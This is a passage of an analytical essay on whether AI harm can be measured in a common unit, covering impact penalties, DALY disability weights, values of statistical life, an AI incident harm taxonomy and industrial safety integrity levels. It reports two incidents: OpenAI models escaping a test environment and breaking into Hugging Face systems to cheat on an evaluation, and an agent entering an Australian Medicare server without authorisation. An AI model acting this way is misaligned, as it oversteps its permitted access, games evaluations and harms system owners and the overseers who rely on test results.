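Even a complete definition of harm would not guarantee a usable metric. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that no program monitoring a sufficiently expressive AI system as it runs can always predict correctly whether the system's next action will be harmful. This is a worst-case result, and a program may still be able to make correct predictions for a more restricted system.

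### How little information about values might be enough

A measure that takes some account of values may still need far less information than full value learning, as Krakovna hoped. She also told AXRP that a separate penalty for impact might make an AI's objective easier for people to interpret.

For the two hospitals, one bit is enough to tell the assistant which file matters. Identifying one record in a database of a million takes about 20 bits, and identifying any 1,000 of them takes about 11,400 bits, less than two kilobytes. Someone still has to find out which records matter, and that may take most of the effort.

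For a very capable agent acting in the open world, the requirement could be far greater. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a lower bound for an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective based on outcomes. To keep its expected performance at or above a safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$, the objective must contain at least

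$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(V^{\dagger} \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\bigr)$$

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best objective chosen without any information about those preferences. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probabilities are. The division by $p$ reflects the need for backup plans, since the agent may be unable to achieve any particular safe outcome.

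With $V^{\dagger} = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the amount needed in practice to be prohibitive. In their example of a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description of one. It gives numbers that large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or hard to bring about. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still assumes no generalisation between groups.

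The agent needs far less information about preferences if something restrains it. Marklund and colleagues also considered a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving, and proved that with any positive amount of information about preferences, there is an objective and a penalty strength that make the agent do better on average than the default. The default must leave room for improvement, meaning that some default policies that look equally good turn out better than others. This approach combines a general restraint with a little local information. The theorem gives neither the size of the improvement nor a way to find the right penalty strength, so the AI may be only barely useful.

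Naiff and Goel give reasons to think that learning what counts as impact would be easier than learning values. The measure has to be accurate only for the low-impact actions the agent is allowed to take, and overestimating an impact usually costs only some usefulness. People may also agree more about how big a change is than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler, in their example, would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act. Where people disagree, a cautious designer could use the highest impact that anyone assigns:

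$$d = \max(d_A, d_B).$$

But this rule could make an AI nearly useless when many people are involved. For example, it would stop AlphaGo if even one person cared most about humans being better at Go.

Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact score as a reason to ask the designer for feedback, instead of as a penalty. People would then have to give information about values only for the cases the measure flags. At the chemical plant, one answer about which waste is toxic could settle the choice between two reactions. But if the AI asks only when the mass of waste is large, it will never ask about a small toxic release.

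## Whether harm differs too much between settings to share a unit

A designer who accepts that a safety metric needs information about people's values can still hope to measure every harm in one unit, so that the harm from a missing allergy note can be added to the harm from a bounced rent payment. Critics argue that settings differ too much for this. Their arguments are easier to judge if we separate variation in facts from variation in values. Deleting a record may kill a patient in one hospital and mildly annoy a clerk in another. The facts vary here, and a common unit can handle that by giving the two deletions different scores. Values vary when people disagree about how bad the same consequence is, which makes it much harder to agree on a unit.

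### Tools that travel badly

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a "portability trap", in which a tool designed for one social setting misleads people or does harm in another. Programmers learn to value code they can reuse anywhere, so they may treat predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee as the same problem of sorting people into two groups. The paper is about fairness in machine learning, but its argument applies equally to safety.

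The same kind of mistake has different consequences in different settings. Suppose two programs each misclassify 25 people in 1,000, so both are 97.5% accurate. Program A makes 5 false positives and 20 false negatives, and program B makes 20 false positives and 5 false negatives. In a court, where "positive" means a defendant is a high risk, a false positive can keep someone in jail needlessly, so A may well be the better program. For an employer screening job applications, "positive" means an applicant looks suitable. A false positive then leads to an extra interview, while a false negative shuts out a good applicant, so B is better.

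The argument runs as follows:

1. Every tool includes assumptions about its setting, such as which mistakes do the most damage.
2. Some of these assumptions are false in other settings, where the tool will mislead people.
3. A designer who models one setting in enough detail to avoid this ends up with a tool that fits only that setting.
4. So no tool is both accurate and portable.

This is a good argument against carrying an error rate from courts to employers. But a needless month in jail and a lost job might still share a unit of harm. The two settings differ mostly in what happens after a mistake, which is a matter of fact. Another of Selbst and colleagues' examples also involves a matter of fact. A program's guarantee of limited racial disparity may fail because judges follow its advice only some of the time.

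People can disagree about what to count because their values differ. Journalists at ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, because its error rates differed between groups. The company that made it replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Selbst and colleagues point out that mathematics alone can't settle which definition of fairness to use, and that writing one into code means taking a side. They also think courts in different jurisdictions may have such different concerns about fairness that a system built for one doesn't work well in another.

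### One email, two uses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that people usually can't judge whether an AI model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse to write many ordinary marketing emails.

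As with the two hospitals with swapped files, the harm depends on facts about the use that the model's output doesn't reveal, so no score based on the output alone can measure it. Safety engineers in older industries would find this dependence on use familiar. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on the most advanced AI models more often study properties that aren't tied to one application, such as the ability to evade human control.

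The argument still allows a common unit of harm. Suppose a shop sends 1,000 emails and nobody loses anything, while a gang sends 1,000 nearly identical ones and 20 people lose 500 euros each. The harm is 0 euros in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The model has no single score, but euros measure the loss in both.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse. They say it applies less strongly to accidents and accept exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way don't help. The case for looking at the model is also stronger for AI agents than for the chatbots of 2024, because an agent that both writes the email and builds the fake web page can see enough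 to recognise the fraud.

### Who draws up the list

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) observe that lists of AI risks come from institutions with their own purposes. Companies, for example, often want a list that helps them set priorities and satisfy regulators. Domino and Weedon conclude that supposedly objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address.

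Domino and Weedon give the example of a recent incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data for cheating on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent. Independent investigators listed several human decisions that had contributed to the incident, but treated governance as outside their remit. Domino and Weedon argue that describing risk as something inside the model draws attention away from accountability and people's rights.

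Domino and Weedon's point doesn't rule out a common unit, because a quantity that people choose to measure can still be the same everywhere. People chose the kilogram, and a kilogram of rice in Lima is still a kilogram in Lagos. The point is a stronger objection to any claim that a list of harms is complete. A kind of harm that nobody has listed adds nothing to the total, and the people who suffer it may have had no say in the list. Deciding what belongs on the list is a value judgement, even if counting cases afterwards is a matter of fact.

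### Harms that people refuse to trade

A common unit implies rates of exchange between harms. If a death scores 1,000 and a headache scores 1, then 1,001 headaches are worse than a death. Many people reject any such rate and say that no number of headaches is as bad as a death.

A single number can respect that view. Let $D$ be the number of deaths in an incident and $h$ the number of headaches, and score the incident as

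$$D + \frac{h}{h+1}.$$

The second term never reaches 1, so a death always scores more than any number of headaches. But adding scores across incidents breaks this ordering. An incident with one headache scores 0.5, so two such incidents add up to the score for a death. Someone who refuses to trade deaths against headaches can therefore rank incidents, but can't measure them in a unit that adds up.

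Refusing to weigh deaths against minor pains is hard to maintain when the deaths are only possible. Driving to a pharmacy for painkillers carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash. Someone who would accept no risk of death to relieve a headache would have to stay at home. Most people go, so in practice they accept some rate of exchange between small risks of death and minor pains.

Other harms are hard to compare even for one person. Suppose a widow can't say whether it would be worse to lose her husband's letters or 5,000 euros. If the two losses were equally bad for her, losing 5,010 euros would be worse than losing the letters, but she may still be unable to say which is worse. Philosophers use cases like this to argue that some harms are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. A sceptic can answer that she doesn't know her own preferences precisely. Either way, a metric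 that gives both losses an exact score is more precise than her own judgement. A more cautious metric would need to leave some pairs of harms unranked, within a single household as well as between countries.

### A year of healthy life

Public health researchers have used a common unit since the 1990s. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury around the world, and expresses the result in *disability-adjusted life years*, or DALYs. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

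$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost to early death} + \text{years lived with a condition} \times \text{disability weight}.$$

The *disability weight* is a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). In the 2010 version of the study, blindness has a weight of 0.195, so ten years of blindness count as 1.95 DALYs. A patient who dies of a penicillin reaction with 40 years of life ahead loses 40 DALYs. The unit covers every disease but nothing outside health, so the bank customer's bounced rent payment counts as zero unless it makes someone ill.

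The weights depend on what the researchers ask and whom they ask. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* describes how both changed. At first, a panel of public health experts assigned weights according to how far a condition limited daily activities. For a 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals judged the social value of preventing one condition rather than another. After much criticism, the researchers started again for the 2010 study and asked the public.

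### Which of these two people is healthier?

In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries on the web. Interviewers gave short, plain descriptions of two imaginary people in different states of health and asked which was healthier. Each household respondent judged 15 random pairs from a pool of 108 health states, and the web survey covered all 220.

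The researchers turned the 379,492 answers into a scale with a *probit regression*. It gives each state $i$ a position $v_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ judged healthier than } j) = \Phi(v_i - v_j),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people split evenly, the two states have the same position. If 84% choose one, they are 1 unit apart, and if 98% choose it, they are about 2 units apart. Distances therefore come from how often people disagree. If everyone agreed that a broken hip is worse than a cold, their answers to that question would not show how much worse. Reading these distances as amounts of lost health requires the assumption that people disagree less the bigger the difference is, in just the way the formula describes.

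The positions are not yet tied to death, so the researchers asked some web respondents to compare health programmes. One programme might save 1,000 people from immediate death, and another 5,000 people from living with a condition for the rest of their lives. Someone who finds the two equally beneficial gives the condition a weight of roughly $1{,}000/5{,}000 = 0.2$.

Salomon and colleagues then compared each survey's results with those of all surveys combined. The correlation was 0.9 or higher everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Respondents in Tanzania had the least education on average and web respondents the most, yet the two groups' results had a correlation of 0.89. The researchers called this strong evidence against the common belief that such judgements vary widely between cultures.

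These surveys are the best evidence that people in very different places can share a unit of harm, but the agreement is more limited than it appears. The combined results include each survey's own answers, which raises the correlations somewhat. The household surveys did not ask about the programmes, so we cannot tell from them whether people in different countries would trade disability against death at the same rate. The researchers also chose to ask about health rather than well-being, because they thought well-being would depend more on local conditions. For example, disability insurance can make the same loss of health easier to live with.

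This choice may help explain some surprising weights. Complete hearing loss has a weight of only 0.033. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20, and the weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to about 0.01. Short descriptions may also have contributed, because they left out consequences such as depression. After critics objected to some of the wording, a later European survey added social isolation to the description of severe hearing loss.

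### A lost toe in Japan

That European survey, *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, covered Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and the study's 2013 weights combine its answers with the earlier ones. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) asked 37,318 people in Japan the same kinds of questions. The rank correlation between the Japanese and the 2013 weights was 0.88, but 55 of the 226 weights compared differed by more than a factor of two.

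| Condition | 2013 weight | Japanese weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amputated toe | 0.006 | 0.080 |
| Moderate heart failure | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Kidney failure, on dialysis | 0.571 | 0.278 |
| Cancer that has spread | 0.451 | 0.230 |
| Untreated spinal injury at the neck | 0.732 | 0.707 |

A year of moderate heart failure is as bad as 12 years without a toe on the 2013 weights, but only as bad as about six months without one on the Japanese weights. Two sets of weights can therefore correlate highly across hundreds of conditions even when some weights differ greatly and a few conditions rank in a different order.

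Some of the differences may come from the survey itself. The Japanese weight is 0.424 for a moderate infection but 0.242 for a severe one, probably because of a translation problem. The questions about health programmes also failed in Japan, where people's answers barely distinguished mild conditions from severe ones. The researchers had to use answers from the 2010 study to link their results to death, so the Japanese scale isn't fully independent of that study.

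But the differences follow a pattern. Japanese respondents gave higher weights to injuries and to hearing and vision loss, and generally lower weights to mental illness and addiction. An earlier ranking exercise in 14 countries found similar tendencies in Japan. Nomura and colleagues suggest that Japanese weights may be better for setting priorities within Japan, but that common weights are still preferable for comparing countries.

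*Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) found much less agreement in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town. The researchers interviewed 677 people about 51 conditions, and the correlation with the 2010 global weights was only 0.44. An untreated broken forearm had a weight of 0.488 in Lavender Hill and 0.043 in the global study. The researchers think that people in the suburb may value physical mobility more than mental functioning. Different circumstances could also explain part of the gap, since a broken arm may limit a manual worker more than an office worker.

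Some of the Cape Town results look like noise. Respondents rated moderately impaired vision as worse than blindness, and mild dementia as worse than moderate dementia. The interviews were in English, although some respondents spoke Afrikaans at home. So we can't tell from the low correlation how much of the disagreement is about values.

Differences within a country can also be large. Neethling and colleagues cite a study in Zimbabwe of 22 conditions from the 1996 weights. Health professionals there ranked the conditions almost as the global experts had, with a correlation of 0.91, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.34 with those of the Zimbabwean public. Separate weights for each country would not have removed that disagreement.

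### What people will pay for a smaller risk

Governments also need to decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth its cost. For this, economists estimate the *value per statistical life*. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe, 2019) describes it as people's willingness to give up some of their own income for a lower risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay 500 dollars to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay 5 million dollars to prevent one expected death. The value per statistical life is then 5 million dollars, although nobody has named a price for a particular person's life.

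Even in money, which looks like the most general unit available because it can also measure the bounced rent payment and the stolen savings, the value of the same risk of death varies enormously between countries. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) calculated that the average value of a statistical life is $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. Their estimates for 189 countries range from $45,000 to $18.3 million.

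Most of this variation need not reflect disagreement about the value of life. Suppose one worker earns 2,000 dollars a year and another earns 4,000, and each would give up 1% of a year's income to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Their implied values of a statistical life are 200,000 and 400,000 dollars, though both give up the same share of their income. Economists call this an income elasticity of 1, meaning that 10% more income raises the value by 10%. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) found an elasticity of about 1 in poorer countries and about 0.55 in richer ones, where 10% more income raises the value by only about 5.5%.

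Whether to use these local figures or a single global one depends on what the score is for. The local figures help a government judge whether the people who benefit from a policy would think it worth the money, but they are a poor measure of harm across countries. On the averages above, an AI system that caused one death in a high-income country would score as badly as one that caused 60 deaths in low-income countries, and a company could improve its score by testing risky products in poorer countries. An evaluator could instead use DALYs, which would count deaths at the same age equally wherever they happened, or assign the same sum of money to every death. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* includes a global base estimate as well as estimates for groups of countries, with guidance on adjusting them.

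### Thirteen ratings for each incident

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* already applies the same scale to AI incidents in every field. It rates cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, on 13 types of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and violations of human rights. Each type has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. A language model reads the reports and assigns the levels.

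The scale avoids most of the problems with exchange rates because it doesn't combine the 13 ratings into one number. If incident A is rated at least as high as incident B for every type of harm, and higher for some, A is worse. If A caused more financial loss and B more physical harm, the scale leaves them unranked unless somebody adds weights.

Ten of the 13 types come from an earlier list, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and the sexual exploitation of children. As Domino and Weedon would expect, the list depended on what its makers thought to include. The scale also leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Because Negligible includes cases where nobody reported any harm of a given type, a low level may only mean that the reports were incomplete.

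According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The Tracker gives no figure and refers to a forthcoming article. Without a figure, readers can't tell much about the model's accuracy, since two experts may agree closely or hardly at all. Separate figures for each field would also be useful, because a model could match experts well on car crashes and badly on privacy without the average showing it.

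### A breach that did little damage

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to make the Medicare statistics server follow its instructions without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, got a list of files and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files.

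OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise said that nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He called the direct effects minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), but he also called the breach "unacceptable" (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026) and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

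The breach scores zero in DALYs. On a scale like the MIT tracker's, it would probably be Negligible for physical harm and financial loss. Albanese's reaction could still fit such a scale if he was thinking of risk. An agent that can give a server instructions might have done far worse. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI had documented it by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. Anyone else who found the same weakness in those 83 days might have used it. A metric of expected harm can include these possibilities, but someone would have to estimate how likely they were.

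However, Australians may be objecting to more than the risk. Suppose investigators proved that nobody else would have found the weakness and that the agent would never have touched anything important. Australians could still object that a foreign company's software had entered a government computer without permission, and that the company had kept quiet for weeks after finding out. A householder can object in the same way to an intruder who reads the gas bill and leaves, even though the intruder has harmed nobody on the counterfactual account of harm.

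Selbst and colleagues make a similar point about fairness. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. She loses her job either way, so a measure based only on outcomes would score both dismissals the same.

A defender of damage scales can call the intrusion a wrong rather than a harm and leave it out. The metric then works as intended, but a score of zero no longer means that an action was acceptable. The metric could instead record unauthorised access separately, under a rule that could be the same in every country, although each agency would decide which files are public and who may read the rest. Nobody has a rate for converting unauthorised access into years of healthy life. Its cost in money is not a simple substitute either, because the score would include what the Australian government spent on a taskforce and a rapid review, and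 the government spent that money because it had already judged the breach to be serious.

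## What safety standards share across industries and what each sets for itself

Engineers who build aircraft, cars and chemical plants have no common unit of harm, but they have to decide how reliable a brake or a valve must be. Their safety standards do this with integrity levels, which generally get stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse.

IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in any industry, has four *safety integrity levels*, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4. The aviation standards have five *development assurance levels*, from E up to A, the strictest. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has four *automotive safety integrity levels*, lettered in the opposite order, from ASIL A up to ASIL D, the strictest.

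### From a possible failure to a level

*How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen et al., 2015) explains that the procedure is much the same across industries. Engineers list everything the system does and consider what would happen if it did each thing wrongly, too late or not at all. They trace the effects of each failure through the rest of the system and classify the result by severity. Then they look for anything that would limit the damage, such as a backup, and assign a level. A higher level requires more reviews, tests and analyses, which makes the system considerably more expensive to develop.

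Aviation has a fixed list of severity categories, each with its own level:

| Category | What the failure could do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Kill many people or destroy the aircraft | A |
| Hazardous | Seriously injure or kill a relatively small number of people on board | B |
| Major | Leave the aircraft or its crew less able to cope with adverse conditions | C |
| Minor | Reduce safety slightly | D |
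| No safety effect | Nothing that affects safety | E |

IEC 61508 isn't written for any particular industry, so each project has to define its own severity categories. The standard gives "catastrophic", "critical", "marginal" and "negligible" as examples.

Each level also corresponds roughly to a failure rate. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, set out the approximate hourly rates for several standards side by side, including one for the ground systems that guide air traffic:

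| Failures per hour | Any industry | Aircraft | Air traffic systems | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | | A | AL1 | |
| $10^{-8}$ | SIL 4 | | | ASIL D |
| $10^{-7}$ | SIL 3 | B | AL2 | ASIL B and C |
| $10^{-6}$ | SIL 2 | | | ASIL A |
| $10^{-5}$ | SIL 1 | C | AL3 | |
| $10^{-4}$ | | | AL4 | |
| $10^{-3}$ | | D | AL5 | |

A rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Lohn admits that reducing the levels to failure rates does the standards a disservice, since most of their text is about how to do the work.

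An hourly rate doesn't suit a function that is idle most of the time, such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency. For these, IEC 61508 has a second scale, which allows one failure in 10 uses at SIL 1, one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4. The two scales agree for a function that people need about once a year. A valve that fails once in 100 uses then fails about

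$$\frac{10^{-2}}{8{,}760 \text{ hours}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

times per hour, close to the hourly rate for SIL 2.

The per-use scale would be badly misleading for a function in constant use. Suppose a program checks 1,000 prescriptions a day and makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 checks. That rate matches the per-use figure for SIL 4, but it means one dangerous mistake every ten days, which is too often for any level on the hourly scale. Lohn calculates that a program classifying ten images per second would have to get 99.999997% of them right to reach even level D in aviation.

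### Grading a car's headlights

ISO 26262 takes more than severity into account. Engineers grade each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries they may well not survive).
- **Exposure** runs from E1 to E4 and describes how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure is dangerous.
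- **Controllability** runs from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The level that the standard assigns to each of the 36 combinations follows from the sum of its three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Half of the combinations have a lower total and need only ordinary quality management.

Quéré and Baufreton (2017), in *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système*, use the example of a car that loses its headlights at night on a road without street lights. One might grade it as follows:

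1. The car could leave the road or hit a pedestrian at speed, so the severity is S3.
2. Many people drive on unlit roads at night, but not on most trips, so the exposure is E3.
3. Most drivers could brake and stop somewhere safe, though some would not manage it, so the controllability is C2.

The total is 8, which gives ASIL B.

The same headlights can get a different level if the car is used differently. If the car is sold only in a city where nearly every street is lit, exposure falls to E2 and the level to A. If the car drives itself using cameras that need the headlights, and nobody on board can take over, controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to C. Lohn expects automation to move some functions to higher levels for this reason.

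These differences are matters of fact, and one grid can handle them all. But the grid also makes a value judgement by always counting one step of severity as much as one step of exposure. A failure that people may not survive, in a situation of medium probability, therefore gets the same level as one they will probably survive in a situation of high probability. Another industry could reasonably give severity more weight. Adding the three numbers also assumes that their steps are equal, as averaging severity grades does, although the numbers are only ordinal labels.

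### Ten million cars and one fleet of aircraft

The same failure rate can lead to very different numbers of accidents. Suppose ten million cars each drive for an hour a day, and a function in each car fails dangerously at a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, the limit for ASIL D. The expected number of dangerous failures per year is

$$10^{-8} \times 10{,}000{,}000 \times 365 \approx 36.$$

At the same rate, a fleet of aircraft that flies 50 million hours a year would have $10^{-8} \times 50{,}000{,}000 = 0.5$ failures a year, or one every two years. At the stricter rate for level A, it would have one every 20 years.

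Which fleet suffers more harm depends on how severe each failure is. If every failure kills one person in a car but 150 in an aircraft, a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ leads to about 36 deaths a year on the road and 75 in the air. Level A would reduce the air deaths to 7.5.

If the car and the aircraft have the same failure rate for this function, an hour in either carries the same risk from it for the individual traveller. A regulator concerned with each traveller's risk could therefore set one rate for both. A regulator who wanted to limit the number of accidents would be stricter with the cars, and one who wanted to limit deaths would be stricter with the aircraft. The failure rate alone does not determine which of these aims is right.

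### Software without failure rates

Several standards do not assign failure rates to software. Lohn quotes MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, according to which the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. According to DO-178C, the aviation software standard, the likelihood of an error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

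Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can test thousands of valves and count how many break. A software error is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. A navigation program that fails below sea level could run for years in Switzerland and then fail on its first day at the Dead Sea. Its failure rate therefore depends on where people use it as well as on the quality of the programming.

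For software, then, a level mostly prescribes how much care to take. Quéré and Baufreton, presenting the work of a French group of safety engineers from several industries, point out that the standards contain no direct measure of how much software contributes to a system's safety. Assessors instead check things they can observe, such as whether somebody reviewed the requirements and how much of the program the tests covered. In aviation, levels A and B take about the same effort, far more than level C, which in turn takes far more than level D.

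Industry standards also differ in which development methods they recommend. For software at the highest safety level, the railway standard strongly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check what a program does. The aviation standard does not recommend them even for level A.

It is therefore hard to say whether the top levels in different industries are equivalent. Quéré and Baufreton thought engineers could compare them qualitatively across factory automation, cars, nuclear plants and railways, where the standards prescribe methods. They left open whether the equivalence could be quantified and how aviation's level A compares with the rest. Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues compared six standards in *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* and offered only "tentative" classes of equivalent levels.

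### The line between acceptable and unacceptable

Despite these differences, Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, found the same scheme in every industry they considered. Each severity has a maximum tolerated probability, which is lower for worse outcomes. They call these limits the "risk acceptability frontier". Railway standards emphasise how often a failure happens and space standards how bad it is, but Blanquart and colleagues regard this as a choice of presentation. Anyone who knows the frontier can convert a severity into a tolerated probability and back.

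They add the condition that the frontier must be well defined. Suppose manufacturers in two industries both report that a certain failure could break an operator's arm. If one industry tolerates that injury once in 100,000 hours and the other once in ten million, the same report implies a different failure rate in each. Conversely, a rate of one in ten million hours could mean that the first industry is guarding against deaths and the second against broken arms.

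The frontiers in aviation and the car industry seem to differ. A failure that would kill one person on board an aircraft counts as hazardous, which means level B and a maximum rate of about $10^{-7}$ per hour. A steering failure that would probably kill a car's driver, in a common situation and with no way to regain control, gets ASIL D and a maximum rate of about $10^{-8}$ per hour. The car's failure has to be ten times rarer, even though both kill one person. The difference might reflect the larger number of cars rather than a higher value placed on a life.

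The industries also treat backups differently. Lohn notes that under ISO 26262, engineers can divide an ASIL D function between two independent parts, each built to ASIL B. According to Quéré and Baufreton, aviation allows this kind of reduction only once, at the level of the whole system. The railway and space standards give no specific guidance on it, and the nuclear standards don't consider it. So a design with two independent parts could receive different levels in a car and in a nuclear plant, even if its failure would do the same damage in both.

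Some of the confusion is only about words. *Benchmark study on international functional safety standards* found that different standards use similar terms with different meanings. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on EXCROSS, a project to find safety research that different kinds of transport could share, compares the result to the Tower of Babel. A conversion table could fix the clash between aviation's A and the car industry's A, but it could not determine where the frontier should be. Quéré and Baufreton did not expect companies to reuse whole systems in another industry on a large scale, though they thought industries could share tools such as safety analysis methods.

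### When a worse outcome gets a lower level

Safety levels cover accidental failures. Blanquart and colleagues also considered *security levels*, which cover deliberate attacks, and found that the two do not match even within one aircraft.

In the aviation security standard, a protective function's security level depends on how far it reduces the likelihood of a successful attack. There are five grades of likelihood, from "frequent" (at least once in 1,000 flight hours) through "probable", "remote" and "extremely remote" to "extremely improbable" (less than once in a billion). A function that reduces the likelihood by one grade gets security level D, by two grades C, by three B and by four A.

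Blanquart and colleagues compare two functions:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Severity if the attack succeeds | Catastrophic | Hazardous |
| Likelihood without the function | Extremely remote | Frequent |
| Likelihood with the function | Extremely improbable | Extremely remote |
| Safety level | A | B |
| Security level | D | B |

The first function protects against the worse outcome but gets the lower security level because the attack was already very unlikely. The security level measures how strong the protection must be, while the safety level measures how carefully engineers must build it. Similarly, a bank might need only a simple lock on a vault that hardly anyone can reach, but it would still want to be certain the lock worked.

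The likelihood of an attack depends on the attackers' motives, skills and knowledge, which engineers can't control and may not be able to predict. If someone publishes a weakness in the aircraft's software, an attack can go from remote to frequent overnight without any change to the aircraft. Blanquart and colleagues therefore suggest using the safety level to set how carefully a function must be built, and setting the strength of its protection separately, by studying who might attack and how. A single grade for both would hide whether a function needed stronger protection or more careful construction.

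### Medical devices and AI

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. If a manufacturer can't reduce a risk any further, it may still be able to show that the medical benefit outweighs it. An implanted defibrillator that occasionally gives a needless, painful shock can be acceptable for a patient whose heart might otherwise stop, but a fitness tracker that gave the same shock would not be.

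European standards bodies are taking a similar approach to AI. In May 2026 they circulated a draft standard, prEN 18228, to support the EU's AI Act. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), describes how an AI system's *provider* should manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, has to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

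The draft covers more kinds of harm than the standards for aircraft and cars. It applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it can cover a loss of privacy even if nobody loses a day of healthy life. Damage to property, data or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. Deleting a note of a patient's penicillin allergy would count, but deleting an expired canteen menu probably would not. The draft excludes risks to organisations themselves, such as the cost to a bank of repairing its own ledger.

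Like ISO 14971, the draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. Providers must set these criteria in the context of the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that sells the same assistant to hospitals and banks could therefore need two sets of criteria. An annex discusses how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for interfering with them, but it is for information only.

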